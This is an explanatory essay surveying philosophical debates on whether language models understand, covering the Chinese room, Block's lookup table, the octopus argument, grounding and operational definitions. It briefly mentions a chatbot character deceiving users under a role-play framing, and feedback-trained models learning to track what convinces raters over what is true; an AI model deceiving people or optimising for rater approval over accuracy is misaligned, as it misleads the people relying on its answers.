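If things with minds seem minded 99% of the time and refrigerators 1% of the time, the impression that something is minded multiplies the odds that it has a mind by 99. If a mindless system trained on an enormous amount of human writing would seem minded 90% of the time, the same impression multiplies the odds by only 1.1. Nobody knows how often a mindless language model would seem minded, but its training is a reason to expect a far higher figure than for refrigerators. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), people's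 judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphic assumptions.

Cappelen and Dever reply to sceptics that the mere possibility of error does not undermine the evidence for minds in language models. Someone who sees Jones standing over a corpse with a knife can reasonably conclude that Jones is the murderer, although Jones could be innocent. To undermine the evidence, a sceptic would have to name a feature that minds require and show that the models lack it.

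### Model, system or character

The name "ChatGPT" could refer to a network, a deployed system or a character. The network is a fixed set of weights. The deployed system, which users reach through a website, combines one or more networks with hidden instructions, a record of the conversation and often tools such as a search engine. The character is the person-like speaker that the system presents, usually a helpful assistant. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe the character's behaviour as role play, which lets people say that the character is deceiving someone without attributing deceit to the network.

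Suppose a user asks a model to play a sailor who thinks that a sea monster causes the tides. The sailor does not understand the tides, but the network that produces the sailor's lines may be able to explain the tides once the role-play ends. Claims about ability therefore often fit the network or the system better, while claims about belief and desire often fit the character. A doctor deciding whether to trust an answer should ask about the deployed system, since hidden instructions can change the result. For example, an instruction that made Sonnet 4.6 reliable on the car-wash question largely failed inside a long prompt of the kind companies use.

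Chalmers asks which of these things people talk to, and Congdon sets out the four candidates. The model itself is a list of numbers and computes nothing until hardware runs it. A piece of hardware serves many users at once and may pass a conversation to another piece. A "virtual instance", meaning one model running on changing hardware, also fails, because a company can switch models mid-conversation while the user keeps talking to the same interlocutor. Chalmers settles on the thread, a series of processing steps that each receive the record of the earlier ones. On this view, whatever has the quasi-beliefs lasts as long as the conversation does.

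Congdon finds even the thread less unified than it looks. If a user tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once, though the conversation continues. It is then unclear whether the user is talking to someone new or still to a single simulator that can play many parts. One could also generate text by alternating between two companies' models, token by token. Congdon has not tried this but expects the result would still be coherent, in which case neither model alone would be the speaker.

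The philosopher Jonathan Birch concludes that the lasting character is an illusion, because ten exchanges may run on ten copies of a model in ten data centres, with only the text carried over. Keeling and Street reply that the character emerges between the user and the system as each anticipates the other, not inside any one copy. They add that it has beliefs and desires if attributing them is needed for efficient prediction. They present this view as plausible if interpretationism is true, but do not argue for interpretationism.

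In Keeling and Street's own comparison, Roberta and Callum play Dungeons and Dragons as the Ruthless Queen and Cadenza the Bard. We can predict the game far better by attributing intolerance to the Queen than by studying Roberta's neurons. Keeling and Street still deny that the Queen has a mind, because the two players' minds explain the game more simply than four minds would. One could treat a chatbot the same way, with the language model as the player and the assistant as its character. Keeling and Street reject this, arguing that describing how the model functions is not an efficient way to predict conversations. But users can seemingly predict them about as well by assuming that the model is playing a helpful assistant as by attributing beliefs to the assistant, and this assumption also prepares them for the model to play a villain instead.

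### The Chinese room

Searle called his target "strong AI": the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and passes symbols out. Unknown to him, the symbols that come in are stories and questions about them, and the ones he sends out are answers as good as a native speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in three steps:

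1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle also argued more generally that running a program is not enough for a mind, because programs work on symbols by their form alone, minds have contents, and form alone is not enough for content. He was responding to a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories, but he meant the conclusion to cover every program. The argument applies to language models too. Training sets their weights, whereas a programmer would have written Schank's rules, but a person could still carry out the calculations without knowing what the numbers stand for.

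Supporters of the systems reply concede that Searle understands no Chinese, but argue that he is only one part of a system that also contains the rules, the notes and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands. Searle answers that he could memorise all of it and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system, yet still would not know that the Chinese word for hamburger refers to hamburgers. He adds that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough, his stomach would understand too.

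This answer assumes that anything in Searle's head that understood Chinese would have to be Searle. Defenders of the "virtual mind" reply reject that assumption. In an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to David Cole, the people outside ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" and "Where do you live?". The answers would not be true of Searle or draw on his memories. The same program might also answer in Korean as a second speaker, with different memories and opinions. Searle's ignorance of Chinese would then not be evidence about what either speaker understood. The understanding would belong to the speakers, which would be called characters if the program were a chatbot.

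Searle replies that the Chinese part of him knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". His critics dispute this, and he in turn accuses them of assuming that the system understands. The thought experiment shows that someone can run a program without gaining the understanding it is supposed to produce, but it does not rule out that something else gains it.

Some critics add that intuitions about such cases are unreliable. A language model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. A person doing one per second would need more than 6,000 years. Few people can reliably judge what a process on that scale could amount to, although Searle could reply that speed makes no difference to the principle.

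According to the robot reply, a computer shut in a room does not understand, but one with cameras and limbs could, because its symbols would connect with things. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. He also points out that adding causal contact with the world to the program means giving up the original claim. The next section discusses whether such contact is what gives words their meaning.

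Searle agrees that it would be rational, even "irresistible", to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, as long as nobody knew anything more about it. In his view, learning that a formal program produced the behaviour would remove the reason for doing so. This is the kind of specific objection that Cappelen and Dever ask for, but it is incomplete. Searle holds that brains understand because of their biological causal powers, which other materials might also have. He does not identify these powers, so nobody can check whether a given machine has them.

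### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's argument of 1981 is aimed at behaviour alone and leaves open whether the right program could think:

1. In a typed conversation of limited length, only finitely many exchanges are possible.
2. In principle, programmers could list all those in which one of the speakers always replies sensibly.
3. A machine that looked up the conversation so far and copied the next reply from the list would behave as sensibly as a person.
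4. The machine would understand nothing, because the programmers had worked out every reply in advance.

If all four are true, sensible behaviour is not sufficient for understanding, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

The list would be very long. With 50,000 different tokens, the number of strings of 100 tokens, or about 75 English words, is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Most strings of 100 tokens are nonsense, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ strings, far more than the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the observable universe. A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is enough for one bit about each of the 2.5 billion strings of two tokens, but not about each of the 125 trillion strings of three.

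No language model can therefore be Block's machine. A model that gives sensible answers to long questions nobody has asked before must be calculating them from something much more compact than a list. This does not refute Block, whose argument requires only that such a machine be possible. There are also many possibilities between a complete list and understanding. A model could store common passages, fill in templates and apply rough rules, such as recommending a walk whenever the distance is short, and so respond to far more strings than it could store.

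Block's machine is an awkward case for Dennett. Its list is so large that attributing beliefs to it would be by far the most efficient way to predict its replies, so it would count as a believer. An interpretationist can accept this or add a condition about what happens inside the machine. Pelczar takes a view close to the first option in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, holding that an input-output architecture comparable to that of a human brain is enough for a conscious, intelligent mind, whatever internal structure supports it. The essay *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* says that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". But claims about a system's internal workings are falsifiable too. Opening Block's machine would reveal the list, even though no exchange within the length limit would distinguish the machine from a person.

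### Whether understanding requires experience

Someone could accept everything about a system's behaviour and its internal workings and still think that understanding requires consciousness, in the sense of having subjective experiences. To bring out this disagreement, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, imagine a chatbot called Z. It excels on every language test that anyone has devised or will devise, apparently without experiencing anything, and its code, weights and training data are all public. Z is modelled on the philosophical zombie, a being physically identical to a human but with no experiences. Goldstein and Stanovsky offer two working definitions, one for readers who think Z understands and one for those who do not:

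- a system has *functional understanding* of a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert;
- a system has *conscious understanding* of a task if it has functional understanding of it and is also conscious.

By the functional definition, chess programs understand chess, and Block's machine would understand conversation up to its length limit. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that a machine with finite memory must eventually fail, because there are infinitely many meaningful texts. This argument works for Z, which faces every possible test. For a test of limited length, they have to rely on the enormous size of Block's list instead.

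The conscious definition has a different fault. Suppose Searle has memorised the rules and answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker. He is conscious and performs well enough, so he meets both conditions and would have conscious understanding of Chinese, which he denies. To exclude him, the definition would have to require that consciousness contribute to the performance, or that the person experience the words as meaning something.

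The demand for experience is older than Searle's argument. Turing quoted the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that by this standard people could not know that anyone else thinks either, and that they normally assume others do out of politeness. By 2010 Searle was describing the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument does not directly support a conclusion about consciousness. One could hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding language.

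The case that understanding requires conscious experience is weak for a subject like the tides. People still understand the tides in dreamless sleep, and they often feel they understand something when they do not. A defender can say that understanding requires only the capacity for experience, but then has to explain what that capacity contributes to predicting high water. The explanation is easier for grief, because how grief feels is part of what there is to understand.

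Others think Z is impossible because consciousness does something that no unconscious process could do. On this view, success on every test would be evidence of consciousness. Current language models do not succeed on every test, so the view does not imply that they are conscious now.

### Consciousness and moral status

If "the model understands the tides" means only that it can answer questions about missing moons and invented planets, the claim implies nothing about whether the model feels anything. If understanding is defined to include consciousness, the claim also requires separate evidence that the model is conscious. The model's own reports are poor evidence because it learned from so many human reports, and it is unclear what else could count as evidence for something without a body. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan asks whether any conception of consciousness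 could fit such an agent. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he looks at how people use words like "conscious" in practical life instead of searching for a definition behind that use.

A being has moral status if it deserves moral consideration for its own sake, and it is a welfare subject if its life can go well or badly for its own sake. *one reason why we might be especially uncertain about ai* distinguishes the two and reports that being a welfare subject is usually considered enough for moral status. Pain affects how well a life goes, but understanding the tides does not. On some theories of welfare, getting or not getting what one wants also affects it, even without conscious feelings. Saying that something has desires can therefore have moral consequences that saying it understands does not. Cappelen and Dever connect the two by arguing that whatever understands and answers questions also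 has goals. They leave consciousness out of their book, but write that their conclusion has massive moral implications.

If language models had moral status, people would also have to decide which entity had it. Researchers have asked whether one octopus, whose cognition is spread through its arms, might be several welfare subjects. Similarly, a network holding a million conversations might be one subject on the view that the network has the mind, and a million on Chalmers's view. Ending a conversation would matter little on the first view, but on the second it might end a subject's existence.

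## Whether text alone can give words meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that text contains only the form of a language, and that no system can learn meaning from form alone, however much text it receives. Their argument is based on what a language model learns from, whereas arguments about behaviour are based on what it does after training.

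### Form and meaning

Form, in their sense, is whatever people can observe of language directly, such as ink on a page, the bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning connects form with something outside language. They define it as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, or what people use expressions to get across. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it.

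Suppose a sailor asks someone on the quay, "Is the tide in?" The conventional meaning of this sentence in English is a question about the height of the water. Bender and Koller treat the link between an expression and its conventional meaning as a second relation. The listener also sees the sailor untying a boat and concludes that the sailor wants to know whether it can leave. Both the conventional meaning and the sailor's intent concern things outside language, the water and the boat. An intent can also concern something abstract, such as a bank account, or an imagined world.

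The argument then has four steps:

1. To understand an expression is to get from its form to the intent behind it, which is about something other than language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for anyone to learn how forms relate to standing meanings or to intents.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning, and does not understand language.

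Bender and Koller use "language model" narrowly, to mean a system trained only to predict strings of text. They say their argument does not apply to systems trained further on, for example, reading-comprehension tests, because such data show how pieces of text are related in meaning. Today's chatbots have all had further training, so the argument as it stands covers only the first stage of their training. Anyone who wants to apply it to ChatGPT has to show that the later stages add nothing relevant.

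### The octopus on the cable

In a story that illustrates the third step, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting how B will reply to A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

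O handles small talk well because B's past replies are a good guide to it. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O fails because nothing B wrote is of any use here.

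When Bender and Koller put the same emergency to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice about bears. According to a comment on the 2026 essay *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and Koller also claimed that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals", which models have long been able to do. A defender could say that later training gave the models the link to the world they had lacked, but then the argument no longer covers them. If the defender instead says that the good advice only looks meaningful, as O's small talk did, then the bear emergency was never a test of meaning.

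The paper anticipates that O might keep producing good replies without learning any meaning. To do so, O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people always have new things to say. But the arithmetic of Block's lookup table showed that a model that answers new messages cannot be relying on a stored list. The dispute is about whether what the model does instead should be called grasping meaning.

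The octopus also has less informative text to learn from than a language model does. A and B have no reason to tell each other what a rope is, whereas a language model is trained on dictionaries, manuals and children's books, which explain such things to people who don't know them. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference, and cite Harnad's observation that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese.

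Two simpler cases isolate the claim. In the first, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees a program run. Someone then asks it to run one. In the second, a model learns from English text and, separately, from photographs without captions, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Both tests are deliberately unfair, because the training left out what they require.

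The Java case is less clear than it looks, because shared code includes unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get some of Java's meaning from these tests, but only if its developer first equipped it to recognise them. They count this as partial grounding, where grounding is a link between symbols and what they stand for. They do not show that a learner couldn't discover the purpose of unit tests for itself, as it discovers other regularities in code. English text contains similar material, such as questions followed by correct answers.

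They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. Infants learning English learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after brief play with a Mandarin speaker, but not after hearing Mandarin on television or radio. These findings are about children and don't show what other learners could do. They also suggest that the children lacked interaction rather than perception, since television already pairs words with pictures.

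### Stochastic parrots

A year later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system that uses probabilities to stitch together pieces of text from its training data "without any reference to meaning". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) They argue that the model produces text without any intent, model of the world or model of the reader, because its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". In their view, the text seems coherent because readers treat it like any other text and imagine someone who meant it.

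Readers do look for an intent behind machine-generated text, sometimes with serious results. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. But people also look for an intent behind text that has one, so the habit isn't evidence that a model's text lacks meaning.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven claims that people make when they call a model a "stochastic parrot". One is that a model merely records which tokens tend to follow which, as much simpler systems did around 2010. According to the essay, the internal states that researchers have found in the models refute this claim. Another is that meaning and reasoning belong to a social practice in which speakers answer for what they say. No improvement in the models could refute this. Bender, Gebru and colleagues connect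 meaning with accountability, and ask whether a system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. However, a court ruling that made a company answerable for its chatbot's statements would not change how much the chatbot understands.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, returned to the phrase in a 2026 blog post, *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. (The 2023 survey of the debate is by a different researcher, Melanie Mitchell.) According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* and the comments on it, Margaret Mitchell applies the phrase to language models but not to "AI systems" in general. She says that the models are not designed to repeat text word for word, but that they "parrot smaller spans of text" that are likely to come next. She also says the phrase is meant to name the mistake of inferring intelligence from fluent language.

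That is a much weaker claim than the one from 2021. Someone who thinks models understand a great deal can agree that fluency alone doesn't prove it. Bender has not softened in the same way. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, which makes it hard to justify general claims about what "AI systems" are or are not.

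### Links between words and links to things

Philosophers distinguish two parts of a word's meaning. Referential meaning is its link to things in the world, such as the link between "high tide" and the water in a harbour. Inferential meaning is its link to other words and to what follows from them. For example, if it is high tide now, the water was lower three hours ago and in most places will be lower again three hours from now.

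Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill use this distinction to attack the first step of the argument. They argued in 2022 that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts, and that a model can learn such roles from text. They point out that many meaningful terms "have no discernible referent at all" (quoted in Søgaard, *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, 2025). "Unicorn" and "nevertheless" are examples. Bender and Koller would answer that a network of links between forms is only a deeper kind of syntax, and that treating it as meaning ignores what people use language for.

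What some words refer to depends on more than their roles in text. In a universe that was the exact mirror image of ours, down to its physical laws, people would have their hearts on the other side and would call that side "left". Apart from the reversed print, every book there would contain the same letters in the same order as its counterpart here. Training on either library would produce the same model, but "left" would refer to opposite sides in the two universes.

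Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that where a text came from helps determine what its words refer to. Their argument belongs to what Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, call the externalist tradition, which holds that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he still referred to elms when he said "elm" because others in his community could tell them apart. Similarly, a person who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can ask who Aristotle was, because the name has passed from speaker to speaker since Aristotle's lifetime. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may refer for the same reason, since the model learned them from people whose words already referred. On this account, the model's word "left" means left because the books it learned from came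 from this universe.

Putnam also imagined an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a portrait of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and its track depicts nobody. Grindrod (2024) asks whether language models are more like the ant and a parrot that has learned the sound of a sentence, or like people who use language. Long chains of writers connect a model's word "Churchill" with the man, while nothing connects the ant's track with him. But such a history doesn't distinguish the model from the parrot, whose sounds also come from people, or from a photocopier, and nobody thinks that a photocopier understands the pages it prints. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald put models somewhere in between. In their view, a model's new sentences have a derivative meaning, because the model copies words and combines them in ways that depend on what made the original text intelligible.

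In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have such intentions. They consider and reject the reply that deferring to a community could take the place of intentions. That reply is vulnerable because when Putnam says "elm", he intends to use the word as other people do, and it is unclear what would count as such an intention in a model. If literal meaning does require the right intentions, a conscious machine that lacked them would still produce meaningless text.

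The second premise is weaker, because someone who accepts undemanding definitions of belief and desire can probably define intention in an undemanding way too. Even if both premises are true, readers can still learn from the outputs, just as they can learn the height of the water from a tide gauge even though the gauge doesn't mean anything by its reading.

### The vector grounding problem

Harnad's question about the Chinese dictionary is known as the symbol grounding problem. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) restate it for systems that compute with vectors, asking whether a model's internal states and outputs can have a meaning of their own or only the meaning that people read into them. They find five notions of grounding in the literature: links to things in the world, links to perception and movement, links between words, common ground between speakers,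 and links to a store of facts. Only the first, which they call referential grounding, matters for this problem.

Some theories explain what a state represents by what the state is for. On such a theory, certain states in a frog's brain represent flies because reacting to flies fed the frog's ancestors, and natural selection kept the states for that reason. Training to predict text mostly gives a model's internal states functions that concern text, but training on feedback can give them functions that concern the world. Suppose that people rate a model's answers about tides and reward it for giving the right times of high water. Training then keeps the states that lead to the right times, and which times are right depends on the sea.

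This works only to the extent that raters check the facts. If they reward whatever sounds right, the states acquire the function of tracking what convinces raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that predicting text alone can sometimes be enough, in limited domains where a model's internal states come to match what the text is about. A later section examines the evidence for such states.

Søgaard objects to any view on which training with feedback is what makes a model's words refer. Suppose a model is already so good at conversation that the feedback stage changes none of its weights. The model before that stage and the chatbot after it are then identical, but the view implies that only the chatbot's words refer. If people copied both files many times, the view would also imply that some copies understand language and others don't, though nobody could find a difference between them.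 Søgaard finds this absurd. Those who explain meaning by history can accept it, because they already accept that a perfect forgery of a banknote is not money. But this kind of understanding is of little use to a doctor deciding which copy to trust, because it makes no difference to any answer.

### Søgaard's six positions

Søgaard sorts the whole debate by two questions: which kinds of meaning language models have, and where their reference comes from if they have any. Writers have defended five combinations:

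1. Models have no meaning of either kind and handle only syntax. Searle and Bender and Koller hold this view.
2. Models have inferential meaning but not reference, as Piantadosi and Hill argue. Baggio and Murphy end up here too, though they seem to accept that history explains reference for some kinds of words.
3. Models have both, and reference comes from inside, because the structure of their internal states resembles the structure of the world. Søgaard's own earlier papers take this view.
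4. Models have both, and reference comes from outside, through the chains of communication that Mandelkern and Linzen describe.
5. Models have inferential meaning, but only chatbots trained on feedback have reference. Patrick Butlin defends this, and Søgaard also lists Coelho Mollo and Millière here.

Søgaard's sixth position is that language models and chatbots have both kinds of meaning, and that the source of reference is internal for some words and external for others. Colour words are good candidates for an internal source because the similarities between colours form a distinctive structure. Proper names are better candidates for an external source, since people called James usually have the name because they were given it, not because they resemble other people called James.

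The case against denying models all meaning is that they do extremely well at judging what follows from a text, which words are synonyms, and what belongs to what category. Søgaard suspects that people who call this "only syntax" disagree mainly about the label. The harder step is from inferential meaning to reference, and here he relies on experiments with word vectors. The vector for "dog" does not resemble a dog. But the distances between the vectors for "dog", "cat" and "car" can resemble the distances between the vectors for the same things in another system, such as a model of a second language or one trained on pictures. If the two arrangements are similar enough, a single transformation W maps one onto the other:

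W xᵢ ≈ yᵢ

Here xᵢ is a word's vector in the first system and yᵢ is its counterpart's vector in the second. Researchers have found such transformations between languages without giving the computer any list of matching words, and have used them to build bilingual dictionaries. Søgaard concludes that the vectors must contain more than inferential meaning, because otherwise this would not have worked.

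That conclusion seems too strong. Two languages can have similar networks of inferences, so one could match them using those networks alone, without linking words to anything outside language. Matching words to pictures is better evidence, and with few or no labelled examples it comes close to the test with the dogs that Bender and Koller thought impossible. They also conceded that unsupervised machine translation would seem to contradict their conclusion if it became as accurate as supervised translation, but they could still say that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Søgaard claims only that the models have "weak" reference, a link to some representation of the world rather than to the world itself, and remarks that people generally have no direct access to the world either.

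Søgaard argues against a purely external source of reference by describing two models that learn from the same sentence, "Benny slams the door". One learns to predict "door" after "slams", and the other learns to predict it after "Benny". Their history is the same apart from their random starting weights, but it seems obvious that the first has understood more. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the right history too. This is a good objection to the claim that history is enough for understanding, but a weaker one to Mandelkern and Linzen, who ask only whether the words refer.

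Søgaard also uses "understanding" more narrowly than his opponents do. He means comprehending a text in its linguistic context, leaving out the situation in which somebody uses the text. The person on the quay would show this kind of understanding by knowing what the sailor asked and what follows from each answer. Bender and Koller also want the listener to notice the boat, so a system could meet Søgaard's standard without meeting theirs.

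### Images and tools

Many current models learn from captioned pictures as well as text, so the second step of the original argument is false for them. Bender and Koller anticipated this case. They wrote that if the training data include something besides form, such as photographs or signs that a listener was satisfied, a system can conceivably learn meaning "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data". A photograph of a harbour at high water may therefore help a model learn what "high tide" refers to, but it helps much less with learning what the sailor wanted.

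Coelho Mollo and Millière see less value in images, arguing that perception and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. An image reaches a model as more vectors, and one can ask what makes those vectors about a harbour, as Searle asked about the robot's camera. If the answer is that training gave them the function of tracking harbours, then training on text with the right feedback could give vectors the same function.

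Tools can provide that feedback directly. A model that can run code receives the results of each program, which the Java example left out. A model that predicts the time of high water and then reads a tide gauge can detect its error without a person pointing it out. If developers use these results in training, they shape the model's internal states, and its use of words about tides is tested against real tides. But if a finished model only consults the gauge during a conversation, the reading enters as more text, which the model must already be able to relate to tides.

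### The argument from next-word training

Another popular argument is based on the goal of training rather than the data. It concludes that because models are trained to predict words, that is all they can do. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. *Against LLM Reductionism* says the word "just" gives most of the force to claims that a model just predicts words, and leaves readers with the false impression that nothing sophisticated happens inside it.

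One reply is that most models can memorise only a small part of their training text, as Søgaard notes, so they have to guess the rest. Someone who has memorised the sonnet can complete "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou ____" with "viewest", but good guesses about a physics textbook require some grasp of what its sentences imply. A second reply, from *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?* on the website If Anyone Builds It, is that training strengthens whatever patterns work well, wherever they come from, so it need not stop at the patterns that people use. The site's example is the board game Go. In 1997 some people expected computers to need a century to beat the best players, and it took nineteen years. However, Go programs can improve by playing and being scored on whether they win, and text prediction has no such score. The comparison fits later training better,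 where a model can try a problem and learn whether its answer was right.

Grzankowski and colleagues place the argument in a larger family, which they call the etiological strategy. In these arguments, the causal history of a model, or of one of its outputs, is the reason for denying that the behaviour is evidence of a mental capacity. Some are exclusion arguments, whose premise is that the history lacks something the capacity requires. One example is the claim that models cannot understand because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Others are superfluity arguments, whose premise is that the history already explains the behaviour without reference to a capacity.

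Exclusion arguments have to prove a negative. A model might learn to represent what people believe and want because this helps it predict what they write. Training on human ratings also favors this, since the reward depends on what people prefer. An exclusion argument also has to show that the missing history is necessary, and Grzankowski and colleagues think cognitive science is too young to establish this. The octopus argument is stronger than most because it gives a reason why the history matters: the information needed to learn meaning is not in the data. People can test this claim, at least in part.

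A superfluity argument succeeds only if the two explanations compete and the one that leaves out the capacity is better. Explaining an action by someone's neurons does not usually rule out explaining it by what they wanted. "It was trained to predict text" is the simpler explanation, but it fits every output a model could produce, so it can't predict which one the model will give. Grzankowski and colleagues use the Sally-Anne task as an example. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model is asked where Sally will look for it. A model that answers "in the basket" may be tracking what Sally believes, or it may be matching the story to many similar ones in its training text. Training to predict text could have produced either. These last two explanations predict different answers when the story differs from the familiar ones, so a tester can compare them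 by changing the story.

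## Defining a capacity by its measurements

A tester who changes the story in the Sally-Anne task still has to say what the answers measure. One radical reply is that a capacity is just the procedure for measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, known as operationalism, you explain what length is by describing how to lay a measuring rod end to end along an object and count how many times it fits.

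Bridgman had practical reasons for this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), his laboratory reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than any achieved before. Every known gauge broke down at these pressures, so he had to devise new ways to measure them. He was also impressed by Einstein's discovery that physicists had never settled what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time, because they had not specified how to check.

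Operationalism is attractive in the dispute about language models because, if people agreed on a test, they could settle whether a model understands contract law by running the test. Some psychologists adopted operationalism for a similar reason, and defined a rat's hunger as the number of hours since it last ate.

The standard objection is that every new test then defines a new concept. Nobody can measure the distance to the Moon with a rod, so astronomers time how long light takes to go there and back. Bridgman accepted that the two methods define two concepts of length, which strictly need two names. He let scientists use one name, only for convenience, if the methods agreed wherever both could be used. Most scientists would say instead that both methods measure the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard operationalism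 as extreme and outmoded.

The objection applies to tests of language models too. BERT scored close to humans on a test of reasoning about arguments until researchers removed a few telltale words. The natural conclusion is that the original test measured reasoning poorly. An operationalist cannot conclude this, because a test that defines a capacity cannot mismeasure it. They can say only that there are two tests and two capacities, and that BERT had one of them.

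Zappa (2026), in *Semantic Knowledge Technologies*, defines understanding by five tests for machines that store knowledge. A machine understands a statement to the degree that it can check it, connect it to what it already holds, derive consequences by traceable steps, act on it by running the relevant computations, and report the limits of what it covers. Zappa thinks that language models cannot hold a description of their own coverage, so a model that answered every legal question correctly could still do badly on the last test. The same model would get full marks under a definition based only on answers. The two results are consistent, but people who hear only the word "understands" will think they conflict.

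An operational description avoids the objection because it states only what a system does under a specified test and leaves open what "understanding" means.

### A passing grade and a bar on ridiculous answers

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, do offer a definition. They follow the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that our idea of a thing's practical effects is our whole idea of the thing. For them, a system's internal workings therefore add nothing to the evidence of how well it answers questions. Their definition starts from a domain, which has four parts:

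- Q, a set of questions;
- Δ, a probability distribution over Q, which can give more weight to common, important or difficult questions;
- A, a set of answers that includes "I don't know";
- S, a scoring function that gives each answer to each question a score from 0 to 1.

An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A system that gives the answer ans(q) to question q understands the domain if and only if it meets two conditions:

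E[S(q, ans(q))] ≥ PG

P[S(q, ans(q)) = 0] ≤ RID

Both apply to questions drawn from Δ. The average score must reach the passing grade PG, which might be 0.7, and the probability of a ridiculous answer must not exceed a very small limit, RID. To set this limit, one can choose a number of questions m that the system should get through without a ridiculous answer, and a small acceptable chance δ that it won't:

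(1 − RID)ᵐ ≥ 1 − δ

For a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions, RID has to be about 0.05%. For 1,000 questions it has to be about 0.005%.

People judge one another by similar conditions. A lawyer can be wrong about a hard case and still understand contract law, but a client would have doubts about one who relied on a clause that isn't in the contract. "I don't know" may be a ridiculous answer to 1 + 1 but a perfect answer to a question that nobody can settle. Leyton-Brown and Shoham permit a very low rate of ridiculous answers because people also have occasional lapses and because no finite test could show that the rate is exactly zero.

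In 2024 they concluded that language models understood only narrow domains, such as the capitals of countries. One of their examples is a puzzle they gave ChatGPT in November 2023. In the puzzle, event B happened during event A, and event C started after A started and ended before B ended. ChatGPT answered that B started before C, on the grounds that C ended before B. The puzzle doesn't give enough information to tell whether B or C started first.

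Models have improved greatly since then, but the standard is strict. Even the five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 2 to 4% of easy prompts wrong on a single try. If only half of those errors were ridiculous, the rate would be 1 to 2%, at least 20 times the limit of 0.05%. But this is weak evidence about contract law, because most of the errors concerned images.

The definition leaves much to the judgment of whoever writes the questions and the scoring function. Two lawyers may disagree about which answers are ridiculous. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also worry that people will leave out questions that seem too obvious to ask, though they suspect that a system without such background knowledge would eventually fail sophisticated questions too. The car-wash replies are a reason to take this worry more seriously, since models that failed to mention the car could do much harder tasks.

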